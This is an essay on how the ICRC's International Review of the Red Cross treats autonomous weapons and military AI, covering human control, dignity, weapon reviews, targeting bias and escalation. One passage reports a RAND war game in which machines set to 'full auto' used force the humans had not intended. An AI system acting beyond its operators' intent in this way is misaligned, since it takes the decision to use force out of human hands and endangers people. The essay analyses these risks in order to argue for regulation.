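# The International Review of the Red Cross on autonomous weapons and AI in war

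## The journal, its issues on technology, and whose views it prints

The *International Review of the Red Cross* (the Review) is an academic journal on humanitarian law, policy and action in war. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that protects and assists victims of armed conflict, produces it with Cambridge University Press. Much of its content concerns international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that limits how parties to a conflict may fight and protects people who are not, or no longer, fighting. Two of its themed issues deal with new technology: "New technologies and warfare" (no. 886, 2012) and "Digital technologies and war" (no. 913, dated 2020). Lawyers, philosophers, engineers, diplomats and ICRC staff write in these issues about autonomous weapons, artificial intelligence (AI) and cyber operations.

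The ICRC also presents its own views in the talks where states discuss rules for such weapons. Readers of the Review therefore need to know whether an argument is the ICRC's own or one its journal has merely printed. The journal has a good formal rule for telling the two apart, though it resolves less than it first seems to.

### From bulletin to academic journal

The ICRC published the first issue in October 1869, as a French-language bulletin for the relief societies that later became the national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies. According to the ICRC's *The International Review of the Red Cross at 150*, the foreword described the publication as "propaganda" for the Red Cross. In 1919 the bulletin's section on the ICRC's own activities became the International Review of the Red Cross. As late as 1988, the ICRC's governing Assembly confirmed the Review as the organisation's official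 mouthpiece. Palmieri (2019), in *To inform or govern*, traces its change from a newsletter for the whole movement to an ICRC organ and then to a scholarly journal, and finds that politics influenced this change considerably.

The Review now appears three times a year, and its editors choose the themes with an Editorial Board of outside experts. Weapons are one subject among many. The February 2026 issue, listed in the blog notice *New Issue* (2026), centred on Colombia's special tribunal for crimes committed in its civil war. Manuscripts that pass a first screening go to double-blind peer review, in which neither author nor reviewer knows the other's identity. All articles accepted for the 2025 volume are free to read.

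The Review follows academic procedure, but its editors work for the ICRC, and the editor-in-chief makes the final decision on every article. *Guidelines for Authors*, by Giaccari and De La Bourdonnaye, also says the Review may reject a submission if publishing it would jeopardise ICRC operations in the field, a rule few academic journals would need. The ICRC can reach prisoners and besieged civilians only if the warring parties let it in, and an article that enrages one of them could lead that party to refuse access. The ICRC's agenda can also shape the Review's themes. The Review's 2025 call for papers, *Upholding Humanity in War*, asked for work that would contribute to an ICRC-backed global initiative on IHL, one strand of which concerns harm to civilians from digital technology in war. Authors are free to disagree with the ICRC in the Review, but ICRC employees decide which disagreements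 to publish. There is no public record of rejected manuscripts, so outsiders cannot measure how much this power has shaped the debate.

### What the ICRC signs and what it only prints

The front matter of both technology issues, *New technologies and warfare* (2012) and *Digital technologies and war*, states that "Only texts bearing an ICRC signature may be ascribed to the institution." All other texts reflect only their authors' views. The rule predates the journal's present academic form. It already appeared in a 1997 issue that still described the Review as the official publication of the ICRC, and there it also covered editorials.

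The Review carries articles by outside authors, articles by ICRC staff writing in their own name, and texts that the ICRC itself signs. No. 913 has all three, and a reader who confuses them will get the ICRC's policy wrong.

Frank Sauer, a German political scientist and one of the outside authors, argues in the March 2021 issue that states should write into binding law a duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. This means, roughly, that people must understand and influence each use of force well enough to make the legal and moral decisions themselves. The ICRC first recommended new binding rules on autonomous weapons in May 2021, so quoting Sauer in March as "the Red Cross view" would have credited the ICRC with a policy it had not yet announced.

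Articles by ICRC staff are easier to mistake for the institution's own position. *Twenty years on* (Gisel, Rodenhäuser and Dörmann, 2020) examines how IHL applies to cyber operations. Gisel headed the ICRC unit for arms and the conduct of hostilities, Rodenhäuser was one of its legal advisers, and Dörmann had been its chief legal officer for twelve years. All three were well placed to know what the ICRC thinks, but they state in the first footnote that they wrote in a personal capacity. They describe the 48-page article as expanding on a 12-page ICRC position paper, which the Review reprinted in the same issue. A diplomat can hold the ICRC to the position paper but not to the article. The article does show how the ICRC's senior lawyers reason, which is valuable evidence of where the institution may be heading.

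The position papers are near the back of the issue, under "Reports and documents". They include the cyber paper and one on AI and machine learning in armed conflict, in which the ICRC insists that such systems should "augment human decision-makers, not replace them". Earlier in the same issue, Michael Pizzi, Mila Romanoff and Tim Engelhardt, from a United Nations data initiative, write that AI's analytical power increasingly exceeds human capabilities, and warn that organisations will be tempted to let it take over decisions. The two texts are compatible, but only the ICRC paper states what the ICRC wants.

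Texts under the heading "Reports and documents" are not necessarily signed by the ICRC. The editors also placed *Reports* (2021) there, a set of summaries of studies with some ICRC affiliation. One of these studies, on the practical elements of human control over weapons, is joint work with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, an independent research body. The editorial at the front is not signed by the ICRC either, although one of its two authors was an ICRC adviser.

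### "New technologies and warfare", 2012

By the time no. 886 appeared, pilots thousands of kilometres away were using drones to strike targets in Afghanistan, Pakistan and Yemen, and large armies had begun to treat cyberspace as a place to fight. Engineers could foresee a drone that would fire without a human command, and some critics already wanted a total ban on such machines. The ICRC had discussed new weapon technologies at a round table in San Remo in September 2011, and the issue reprints the opening address by Jakob Kellenberger, then the ICRC's president.

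The editors included a technology if it automated military tasks, if it made weapons more precise, more persistent or longer in reach, or if it achieved the same effect as older weapons with less physical force. The last criterion covers cyber attacks, which may need no explosion. It also explains why an issue with a robot on its cover has articles on nanotechnology and non-lethal weapons. Other contributors wrote about the law on drone strikes, satellite images as evidence of war crimes in Gaza, Georgia and Sri Lanka, and whether video games should confront players with the laws of war. Alan Backstrom and Ian Henderson covered Article 36 reviews, the legality checks that a 1977 treaty requires states to make before they adopt any new weapon.

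Of the fourteen articles and comments on the theme, three have autonomous weapons or robot warfare in their titles. Hin-Yan Liu wrote on how the law should classify such weapons, Peter Asaro argued for banning them, and Noel Sharkey argued that autonomous robot warfare could be avoided. Asaro and Sharkey belonged to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of organisations that seeks a ban, as did two contributors to a further article on civil society. The Campaign pointed this out in *ICRC on new technologies and warfare*, and noted that the ICRC was still considering its own position. The signature rule allowed the journal to give the case for a ban a prominent place while the ICRC, its publisher, remained undecided.

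### "Digital technologies and war", 2020–21

No. 913 is dated April 2020, but the complete issue went online on 18 March 2021. The editors, Rejali and Heiniger, attribute the delay to the pandemic in *The role of digital technologies in humanitarian law, policy and action*. Production had just begun when Covid-19 spread. Many of the women the Review had invited to write then withdrew or declined, often because they were left with the housework and childcare, and the Review extended its schedule so that men would not dominate the issue. The finished issue had 0.82 female contributors for every male one.

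Some pieces had gone online earlier, among them *Twenty years on* in October 2020. The cover date is a poor guide to what the authors knew. Gisel and his co-authors, for example, last checked their web sources in August 2020, four months after the cover date. On the day of release, the Review held a public discussion, *Digital technologies and humanitarian action in armed conflict* (2021), with the ICRC's president and several contributors.

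Despite its title, the issue is only partly about weapons. After two short testimonies from people whom digital services had helped find relatives, about 170 pages deal with humanitarian work and the role of business. Jo Burton shows how digital cash payments leave a data trail that can expose recipients. Theodora Gazi and Alexandros Gazis weigh the use of big data in emergencies against the risk that someone could re-identify individuals. One example is the phone records of nearly 15 million people in Kenya, which researchers used to track malaria. Kristin Bergtora Sandvik and Kjersti Lohne ask how digital tools affect victims of sexual violence in war, whom designers rarely consult.

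Cyber operations take up another hundred pages or so. The section on "Artificial intelligence, autonomous weapon systems and their governance" runs to just under 90 pages and holds only three articles:

- Nema Milaninia on bias in machine learning and its consequences for international criminal and humanitarian law
- Sauer on why regulating autonomy in weapons is difficult but feasible
- Amandeep Gill, a former Indian ambassador for disarmament, on how multilateral forums can keep up with digital technology

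Sauer's paper is the only one of the three with "weapons" in its title. This is thin coverage for a journal that later readers often cite on autonomous weapons. Issue no. 886, published eight years earlier, devoted more space to them.

The editorial has the same balance. Rejali and Heiniger give about two of their 22 pages to the conduct of war. Their main theme is trust. Aid agencies can work only where local people and authorities trust them, and careless handling of data can destroy that trust. On ethics, their second theme, they argue that a technology's benefits must outweigh its risks and that the people affected should have a say in weighing them. They think these people are often left out because aid workers tend to assess the risks among themselves.

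They sort those risks into three groups. The first is surveillance and intrusion. Attackers have used malware to get into the phones of Syrian refugees, and aid agencies' mapping drones may film people without their consent. The second is misinformation and hate speech on social media, with Myanmar, South Sudan and Ethiopia as cases. The third is the mishandling of personal data, which hackers can steal from an aid agency or which a technology company may hand to a government. They propose digital literacy, stricter data protection and clearer policy inside aid organisations as remedies. All of this is sensible, but only part of it applies to weapons, because nobody consents to being a target, whereas a family can at least in principle refuse to register for a digital payment.

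### The rules, the forum and the definition

On weapons, the Review's contributors argue mostly from a few rules of IHL. The ICRC holds in its *Frequently asked questions* on military AI that IHL applies to every means and method of warfare, including AI, and contributors to both issues largely start from this position. They disagree about whether anyone can obey the rules with a given technology.

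A commander who wants to destroy an ammunition store beside a block of flats must follow three rules. *Distinction* allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives, so the commander may aim at the store but never at the flats or the people in them. *Proportionality* forbids even an attack on the store if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. This depends on what the commander could foresee before the attack, not on how many civilians the attack actually harmed. There is no formula for weighing lives against military advantage, and a separate article by Jason Wright in no. 886 discusses the ambiguity of the word "excessive". *Precautions* are the feasible steps that the commander must take to verify the target and reduce the harm, such as checking that the store still holds ammunition, choosing a smaller bomb or striking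 when the residents are out. The commander must call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

States have discussed whether these rules suffice for autonomous weapons mainly under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols ban or restrict particular weapons. Advocates of new rules often cite its 1995 protocol, which banned blinding lasers before any army had used them in battle. The CCW's member states took up autonomous weapons in 2014, and since 2017 a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which despite its name consists of state delegations, has done the work. (The UN has used the same title for a separate series of groups on information security, which appear in the Review's articles on cyber operations.) CCW states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol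 or a stronger mandate. The Dutch peace organisation PAX wrote in *When algorithms go to war* (2026) that, after more than twelve years of talks, states would have an opportunity later in 2026 to open negotiations on a treaty.

Under the ICRC's working definition, an autonomous weapon system (AWS) selects and applies force to targets without human intervention after someone has activated it. The ICRC calls selecting targets and applying force to them the *critical functions*. Flying, navigating or refuelling without a pilot does not make a weapon autonomous in this sense. A remotely piloted drone falls outside the definition as long as an operator picks the target and fires. Decision-support software that proposes targets to an officer also falls outside it if the officer really decides. An AWS does not need AI, since a simple sensor that triggers an attack can perform both functions.

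Rejali and Heiniger point out that, by definition, the user of an AWS does not know which specific target it will strike, or where or when. This makes the rules harder to apply, because a commander who sends an AWS against ammunition stores has to judge distinction and proportionality at the moment of activation, for a range of strikes that may or may not happen. If a school bus stops beside one of the stores an hour later, the commander will already have judged proportionality without knowing about the bus.

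## Autonomous weapons: human judgement, dignity and control

*On banning autonomous weapon systems* (Asaro, 2012) is the main argument for a ban in no. 886. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, wants a person to consider every use of lethal force before it happens. His view is roughly that a commander who decides once, at activation, about strikes that may follow over the next few hours has not properly decided about any of them. Sauer (2021), in *Stepping back from the brink*, shares most of Asaro's worries but lets the amount of human involvement vary with the weapon, the target and the place. Sauer's position is easier to defend, but it leaves negotiators more to disagree about.

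### The argument from human judgement

Asaro's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. IHL allows killing only within rules such as distinction, proportionality and military necessity (force must serve a legitimate military purpose).
2. Nobody can apply these rules the way a chess program applies the rules of chess. They need interpretation, so in effect they oblige combatants to deliberate, and they assume that combatants are human.
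3. An automated process does not deliberate, and nobody can hold it responsible.
4. Commanders may pass on their authority to use force only to another responsible person, whom they must then supervise.
5. States and individuals therefore have a duty not to let a machine start lethal force unless a human has judged that particular use of force legitimate.

Asaro derives the same duty from human rights law. The right to life forbids arbitrary killing, and he sees no way to guarantee that a killing is not arbitrary without human reason and responsibility. The duty would therefore bind police forces and border guards as well as armies.

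His best evidence for the second premise is the ICRC's guidance on when civilians lose their protection by taking a direct part in hostilities. The civilian's act must be likely to cause at least a certain level of harm, must cause it directly, and must be meant to support one side against the other. A farmer who shoots at soldiers outside his house keeps his protection if he is defending his family against an unlawful attack, but loses it if he is trying to delay the soldiers' advance. The two shots could look identical on camera, and only someone who understands the situation can tell them apart.

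Asaro also asks that the human operator be trained, have adequate information and time to think, and be accountable for the result. He writes that a badly trained operator who confirms a stream of targets on a screen may be "no better than an automaton".

Asaro's argument is weakest where it requires human judgement in every case. The drafters of the Geneva Conventions assumed that people would do the fighting, but this does not show that they prohibited anything else. Soldiers have also long relied on judgements made in advance, for example when they lay anti-vehicle mines, and Asaro himself names mines and some automatic defences as precursors of autonomous weapons. The American law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, whom he criticises at length, had written that the principle of keeping a human in the firing decision is one that a person "either accepts or does not". Asaro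 replies that the law already contains it. He has shown that IHL requires human judgement somewhere, but hardly that it requires it immediately before each shot. That second claim looks more like a proposal for new law, and he does call for a treaty.

Anderson and Waxman also objected that a ban would be unworkable because autonomous weapons would arrive inevitably and in small steps. Asaro answers that inventing a technology does not compel anyone to adopt it. The bans on landmines and cluster munitions did not end their use, but they made the weapons less profitable to produce and more politically damaging to use. He sees the small steps as a reason to draw a line early, before a series of tolerable changes leads to an intolerable result.

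### Machines that might obey the law better

The roboticist Ronald Arkin is the best-known defender of the opposite view. He argues that robots lack the fear and anger that lead soldiers to commit crimes, and that a robot can hold its fire when a soldier would shoot to save his own life. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that would turn IHL and a mission's rules of engagement into constraints and block any action they forbid. Arkin (2014), in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, still presents fewer civilian casualties as a hope and the machines' ability to follow IHL as not yet shown. Sauer cites a 2019 US working paper alongside Arkin for the claim that autonomy could improve compliance.

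Asaro separates what machines can do from what they ought to do, and says that no level of performance would justify letting them decide to kill. On a practical level, he says that if software ever tells civilians from combatants better than soldiers can, armies should use it to advise the soldiers. Remote control already keeps operators out of danger, which removes some of the fear that leads to crimes. This reply holds as long as there is time to take advice and a working radio link to the weapon, but armies want autonomy largely for situations where one or the other is missing. And if the machine really were better, some human decisions to overrule it would kill civilians. Asaro does not try to estimate how many.

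In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), Noel Sharkey, a professor of AI and robotics, thinks the words researchers use for their programs make the machines sound far more capable than they are. Arkin's design includes a variable called "guilt", a single number that rises whenever the system registers an ethical violation, which it needs human input to do. When the number passes a set threshold, the robot stops firing. Sharkey compares this to a thermostat and suggests that "weapons disabler" would be a more honest name. Arkin's governor also sounds more capable than it is. It has no sensors of its own and cannot tell a wheelchair from a tank, so it depends entirely on recognition systems that other people have yet to build. Anderson and Waxman had cited it as work on distinction and proportionality, but it relies on someone else to solve both problems.

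Sharkey's criticism of the vocabulary has held up better than his forecast. He thought machines might achieve some limited visual discrimination, in narrow conditions, within fifty years. Nine years later, in 2021, Sauer reported that advances in computer vision were letting armed forces use autonomous targeting well outside its old niches. Recognising an object still falls far short of understanding why a farmer is shooting, and Sauer, too, thought the technology could not yet deliver better compliance with IHL. But a case for a ban based on what machines cannot do weakens as they improve.

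### Reviewing weapons one at a time

States could examine each autonomous weapon separately, through the Article 36 reviews that treaty law already requires, instead of banning the whole category. In *New capabilities in warfare*, Backstrom and Henderson (2013) explain how such a review might handle autonomy. In their view, a weapon's limitations restrict how an army may use it but do not necessarily make it illegal. They knew of no weapon that could detect civilians near its target. A mine may recognise a military vehicle but fail to detect the civilian car next to it, so soldiers should lay it where they expect no civilian cars. A commander can likewise limit automatic recognition to plainly military objects, such as radar sites.

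Backstrom and Henderson also imagine a system that learns from the targets its human operators approve. Instructors would test it in war games and field exercises. They would gradually give it more autonomy if it judged well, and otherwise keep it away from decisions, like a junior officer who "never quite makes the grade". Backstrom and Henderson offer this as a way round the difficulty of programming proportionality directly, and they acknowledge that Markus Wagner, another lawyer, thinks machines will never be able to judge proportionality at all. The comparison with a junior officer, though attractive, leaves out Asaro's premise about responsibility, because an army can court-martial an officer who passes every exercise and then commits a crime, but it can't court-martial a machine.

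Reviews also have institutional weaknesses. States do not have to disclose them, as the disarmament group Article 36 (2016) pointed out. According to SIPRI's *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy* (2015), testing autonomous functions is complex and expensive. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, still asks who must conduct a review and what it must cover. Noel Sharkey fears that reviews will come too late, because a robot that only locates people is not yet a weapon and is easy to arm afterwards. Backstrom and Henderson's reading of the law would partly close this gap. They count software that analyses targets and proposes a solution as a "means of warfare", so a state would have to review it even before the robot was armed.

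### Killing by algorithm and human dignity

Sauer objects to autonomous weapons even if they hit only combatants and harm fewer civilians than soldiers would. He argues that combatants have dignity too, and that a weapon that selects them by algorithm reduces them to data points. The machine does not understand what killing means, so nobody recognises the victim as a fellow human at the moment of death. In his view, the least people owe an enemy they kill is to carry the decision on their own conscience. Modern wars already place little burden on most citizens of democracies, and he worries that a society in which not even soldiers bear the moral burden of killing may lose respect for life.

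Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, raised the objection prominently in the Human Rights Council in 2013. Lawyers then largely took over the debate. Sauer notes that none of the eleven guiding principles that CCW states adopted in 2019 refers to ethics. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018), however, based the need for human control on ethical concerns as well as on compliance with the law.

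Critics complain that dignity has no agreed meaning. Sauer cites the ethicist Deane-Peter Baker, who calls the objection awkward. Amanda Sharkey (2019), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, gives the most careful version of the complaint. Some writers treat dignity as a right and others as the basis of all rights. Some apply it only to individuals, others to groups, and its meaning has changed over time and between cultures. She accepts that autonomous weapons violate dignity in several of these senses, but points out that other weapons that cause extreme suffering do too. She supports a ban but advises its advocates not to rely on dignity alone.

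Sauer replies that IHL is full of concepts that are hard to define. The law defines civilians only as people who are not combatants, and proportionality has no formula, yet lawyers work with both. Dignity also has legal force in some countries. In 2006 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner, because the state would have used the passengers only as a means of saving others.

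This answers the charge of vagueness fairly well, but it does not explain what makes autonomous weapons special, which is the harder question. Ariadna Pop, a Swiss diplomat with a doctorate in philosophy, raised this question in a personal capacity on the ICRC's blog in 2018, arguing that a missile or an air strike also destroys a person's ability to choose, so if dignity rests on that ability, all these weapons violate it equally. The German case does not help Sauer answer her. Under the law the court struck down, human beings would have decided to shoot, presumably after agonising over it, and the court still found a violation of dignity. The judgment shows that courts can apply the concept, but not that dignity depends on whether a human or a machine decides.

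Sauer's remark about recognising the victim comes closest to an answer, since only a human can do that. But an artillery crew firing at map coordinates recognises nobody in particular. To keep the dignity argument, one has to accept either that the crew's general awareness of killing people is enough or that much of modern warfare already violates dignity. If general awareness is enough, a commander who activates an autonomous weapon may have it too. Amanda Sharkey prefers to base her case on what machines cannot do, which is a clearer argument but, unlike the dignity argument, could be undermined by better machines.

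### Control over the steps of an attack

CCW delegates spent years trying to define lethal autonomous weapons, and some states used the lack of a definition as an excuse for delay. Sauer thinks the search for a definition was a mistake from the start. Older arms-control treaties defined a type of hardware and then counted or banned it. That approach cannot work for autonomous weapons, because engineers can add autonomous functions to almost any weapon, and an inspector cannot see from the outside how much a weapon depends on its operator. Some states proposed to exempt missile defences as "automatic", but engineers have no agreed line between automatic and autonomous.

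Sauer looks instead at whether a human or a machine performs each step of an attack: finding a target, fixing its position, tracking it, selecting it, engaging it and assessing the result. This matters most for the two critical functions, selection and engagement. Asaro had already used the US Air Force's version of this sequence in the Review in 2012. Sauer's contribution is to drop the demand for a human decision every time. He wants a legal duty to keep *meaningful human control*, a phrase that the group Article 36 brought into the debate, and he accepts that such control can take different forms. It depends partly on a weapon's design and partly on how soldiers use it.

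One of Sauer's own examples is the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that circles over an area until it detects a radar signal and then dives into the source. It selects and engages its target without a human, so Sauer counts it as an autonomous weapon that already exists. It targets objects, not people, but Noel Sharkey points out that it cannot tell whether a radar is on an anti-aircraft station or on the roof of a school. Sauer says that targets other than incoming munitions arguably need more human involvement, but he leaves open what that would mean for the Harpy. Limiting the area and duration of its search may or may not be enough. A treaty would have to settle this, because armies already have the weapon.

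The frigate is an easier case. Its defence system selects targets and fires without a human, but only at anti-ship missiles, for short periods and over open sea. Sauer considers it under human control because people set those limits beforehand. Asaro would probably not object, since he was willing to discuss exemptions for missile defence and his principle concerns the taking of human lives. Sauer goes a little further. He thinks that if a mass attack included crewed aircraft and the ship's automatic fire endangered a pilot, the crew's desperate self-defence could excuse that fire afterwards.

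Sauer is as strict as Asaro about weapons used in towns. When an AI-enabled gun on a battle tank speeds up targeting, Sauer requires a human who understands the situation to trigger every shell. But the army bought the gun for its speed. Under fire, the gunner may have only a second or two to confirm what the software proposes, and could become the automaton Asaro describes. A rule about who pulls the trigger cannot prevent this. The rule would also need to specify how long the gunner has and what the gunner can see, and an outside inspector would struggle to check either.

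### Speed and the risk of escalation

Sauer also argues that unregulated autonomy would endanger the great powers themselves. When he last checked his sources, in December 2020, 38 countries had armed drones and 12 had used them in strikes, as had several armed groups. He expected autonomy to spread even faster, because anyone can copy or steal software and civilian firms do most of the innovating. The drone counts are now well out of date. Since 2022, Russia and Ukraine have used cheap drones in far larger numbers than in any conflict he could draw on, which supports his point about diffusion.

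He reports that good industrial practice leaves 0.1 to 0.5 bugs per thousand lines of code, and concludes that a fighter jet with several million lines has thousands of bugs. At five million lines the range is 500 to 2,500, so "thousands" is the upper end. Most bugs are harmless, but an enemy will look for the ones that aren't. An enemy also has every reason to try tricks like putting a strip of tape on a stop sign, which can mislead a car's image recognition. Engineers also cannot remove an individual fault from a machine-learning system as they can from ordinary code.

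Errors matter more when machines react to one another. Trading algorithms already cause sudden market crashes that nobody intended. The worst of them, on 6 May 2010, took about 9% off the Dow Jones index, according to Asaro. Nobody can halt a battle the way regulators can halt a stock exchange. In a RAND Corporation war game, players set their forces to "full auto" to show resolve, and in one case the machines used force when the humans had not meant to. One simulated incident is no measure of how likely this is, but it shows a plausible way for it to happen, in which commanders switch on autonomy as a threat and then lose control of what their forces do.

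Sauer contrasts this with Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on watch in 1983 when a satellite indicated that first one and then several American nuclear missiles were on their way. Petrov correctly judged it a false alarm. He later explained that he had followed a gut feeling, found the supposed attack odd and distrusted the warning system. The story is somewhat weak evidence for human control in general, since a more trusting officer might have passed on the alarm. It is better evidence for the value of delay, because Petrov had time to doubt, and a system that fires at machine speed removes that time no matter who is nominally in charge.

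This also means that Sauer's argument still applies as AI improves. He wrote that machines could only recognise patterns and carry out predefined actions, and that they outperformed humans only in narrow tasks they were trained for. General-purpose models have made that description obsolete. But a more capable machine can still make mistakes, every copy may make the same one, and people still need time to notice.

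Sauer also sees a nuclear risk. Swarms of drones could help find mobile missile launchers, and the Sea Hunter, an uncrewed ship that the US Navy was testing, could follow submarines that carry nuclear missiles. Experts dispute whether such systems would ever make submarines easy to find, but Sauer thinks the fear that they might could be enough to tempt a government to use its missiles before losing them.

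### Three steps and a forecast

Militaries want autonomy mainly for its speed, which is what Sauer fears. A state that gives up that speed alone may lose a battle, so he wants all states to accept limits together. He proposes that CCW states first agree on common language, built around the steps of an attack and a positive duty of human control. They would then share case studies of particular weapons and operations, since no single standard fits both a frigate and a tank. From these they could develop rules for different contexts, with minimum standards for design, such as how a control panel presents information, and required levels of supervision depending on the target, the surroundings and the length of the mission. The plan is sensible, but it includes no way to verify compliance, which is a serious omission given his own argument that inspectors cannot see autonomy from the outside.

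Sauer hoped that public opinion would create the political will. In surveys by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, opposition to autonomous weapons rose from 56% in 2016 to 61% in 2018. It stood at 52% in the United States, 59% in China and 60% in Russia, and in a 2019 European survey it ranged from 60% in Finland to 81% in Ireland. These figures come from a campaign, and they do not measure how much people care. Sauer expected no breakthrough while Trump, Xi and Putin were in power. Trump left office in January 2021 and returned four years later. Sauer also feared that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, might soon lapse. It received its one permitted extension in 2021 and expired in February 2026.

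He predicted that the CCW would probably produce only "soft law", such as a political declaration or a catalogue of good practice, and that the talks might collapse. The talks have continued, but states had still not opened negotiations on a treaty when PAX reviewed progress in 2026, so his pessimism about binding law has so far proved right.

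## AI that advises and code that attacks: bias, decision support and cyber operations

Software that proposes targets for an officer to approve falls outside the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon, so the CCW talks largely leave it out. The officer's approval is, at least on paper, the human decision that Asaro and Sauer want. But several contributors to the Review think such software deserves as much attention as autonomous weapons, because it can shape a decision so thoroughly that the person who formally makes it adds very little.

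### What the ICRC asks for

The ICRC's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict*, published in no. 913, is an edited version of a paper the organisation issued in June 2019. It distinguishes three overlapping military uses of AI. AI can control robots and vehicles, armed or not. It can be used in cyber and information warfare, for instance to produce fake audio and video. It can also inform decisions by sifting surveillance data and advising on whom to attack, whom to detain and for how long, or even on the use of nuclear weapons. The ICRC considers this third use perhaps the most far-reaching.

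The ICRC regards a program that starts an attack by itself as effectively an autonomous weapon. The same image-recognition software can therefore be part of an autonomous weapon in one army and a decision-support tool in another, depending on whether its output triggers an attack directly or goes to a person who decides whether to attack.

The ICRC wants to keep that person involved, mainly because IHL is addressed to people. Combatants must make the judgements the law requires in an attack, they answer for violations, and they cannot transfer this responsibility to software. The ICRC also appeals to moral responsibility and dignity, as Sauer does, and gives technical reasons that are easier to check. A machine-learning system builds its own rules from data, so its developers may not know what it has learned, and it may respond differently to the same situation twice. The system also has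 no concept of the things it names. Researchers tricked one image classifier into labelling a 3D-printed turtle a rifle and a 3D-printed baseball an espresso, and enemies in war will try to trick systems in the same way.

The ICRC argues that keeping a human in the process is not enough. People trust machines too readily (automation bias) and may shift moral responsibility for their own choices onto a machine. They also need to know what the system is doing and have time to intervene. The ICRC therefore suggests that armies may need systems that advise at "human speed" rather than speeding up decisions until nobody can intervene.

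The word "may" makes the ICRC's suggestion vague. A staff planning tomorrow's air strikes can work at human speed, but a ship's crew under missile attack cannot, and the ICRC does not say at what point between these cases its suggestion should start to apply. It does admit an "inherent tension" between building machines to do human tasks and keeping humans central. Its tone has hardened since 2019, when it allowed that decision-support systems might help commanders obey the law. In its questions and answers on military AI, it now writes that new military technologies, including AI, often increase risks instead of making battlefields safer for civilians. In a 2025 submission to the UN, it also insisted that AI tools must not "hinder" human decision-making, which is a broader demand than that they not replace it.

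### Bias and the wrongful attack

In *Biases in machine learning models and big data analytics* (2021), international criminal lawyer Nema Milaninia explains how human prejudices and gaps in data get into machine learning systems. Milaninia is concerned with both armies that use these systems to choose targets and prosecutors who use them to find evidence.

Confirmation bias is the habit of noticing whatever fits an existing belief. Milaninia cites the US inquiry into the air strike of 3 October 2015 on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed 42 people. The crew were looking for a building that the Taliban had seized, and when their coordinates led to an open field, they settled on a large building nearby that seemed to match. The strike involved no AI, but if analysts with the same expectations label the footage used to train a model, the model will learn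 their bias.

Selection bias arises when the training data do not represent the place where an army will use the system. A model that has learned from one region that men with rifles are fighters will misjudge a district where farmers carry rifles to guard their animals. Reporting bias enters earlier, because some events are never recorded. The political scientist Nils Weidmann, whom Milaninia cites, found that violence in Afghanistan was more likely to reach the news where there was mobile phone coverage. The predictions of a program that used such reports to predict danger would partly reflect phone coverage. This might lead to more strikes in well-connected districts, while civilian deaths elsewhere are missed.

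Milaninia also discusses group attribution bias, the tendency to see outsiders as all alike. Psychologists have found that stereotypes and a sense of threat influence how often people see a weapon where there is none. If soldiers influenced in this way label the training images, the system learns to make the same mistake. The operator is the last person who could catch any of these errors, but an operator with automation bias trusts the system and does not check its output.

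Bias can make civilians look dangerous to an AI system. *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (2025), a post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, adds that systems may also fail to detect civilians at all. This error is more insidious in an estimate of civilian harm, because it gives an officer no false alarm to question. If software fails to recognise people sheltering under tarpaulins in a courtyard, it will report the courtyard as empty.

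A biased system can lead to a wrongful attack without anyone having the intent that a criminal conviction requires. The International Criminal Court (ICC) can convict someone of attacking civilians only if that person intentionally directed the attack at them, and an honest mistake of fact is a defence if it removes the intent. A commander who sincerely believed a biased system will probably escape conviction. One who knew that it regularly mistook farmers for fighters and used it anyway is easier to blame but may still be hard to convict. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for this crime, whereas the ICC's statute sets a stricter general standard of intent and knowledge. Responsibility is also spread among everyone who collected and labelled the data, bought the system and relied on it. The state is still responsible for what its forces do, even if no one goes to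 prison.

Prosecutors have the same problem with their own tools. They often prove a common criminal plan by showing a pattern, such as expulsions that follow the same course in village after village. If reports came mostly from villages with phone coverage, or if victims of sexual violence stayed silent, software may find a false pattern or miss a real one. The error may go unnoticed early in a case, because judges can issue an arrest warrant if the prosecution's reading of the evidence is reasonable. They can convict only if the evidence leaves no reasonable doubt, so flawed analysis could put someone in custody for years before a trial exposes it.

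### From body counts to targeting software

Jessica Dorsey, a legal scholar at Utrecht University, argues in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting* (2026) that even an accurate number can damage a commander's judgement, which is a more basic problem than bias. She uses the term "quantification logics" for turning complex legal and ethical judgements into numerical or statistical models, and shows that armies were doing this long before they had AI.

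Dorsey begins her history in Vietnam, where the US Hamlet Evaluation System scored villages on measures such as enemy presence and government control. The inputs were subjective and manipulated, so the scores did not reflect life in the villages. Critics later called the underlying error the McNamara fallacy, after the US defence secretary of the time. Leaders who commit it count what they can measure and treat the rest as irrelevant. US forces also began to estimate "collateral damage", at first mainly damage to infrastructure and later civilian deaths. In the 1990s American planners wanted to link sensors, commanders and weapons in one fast network. After 2001 the United States carried out "signature strikes" on people whose behaviour looked suspicious but whose identity nobody had confirmed, and used a program nicknamed Bugsplat to estimate civilian harm. Dorsey points out that such models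 often left out secondary explosions and other knock-on effects.

The clearest case is the *non-combatant casualty cut-off value*, the number of expected civilian deaths that a commander may accept in a strike before having to ask a superior. Dorsey dates its introduction to 2011, but she also reports a threshold of thirty in the US operation in Iraq that began in 2003, so the practice must be older. In some operations the value was zero. The Pentagon had dropped it from its doctrine by 2018, but Dorsey thinks it still influences allied armies.

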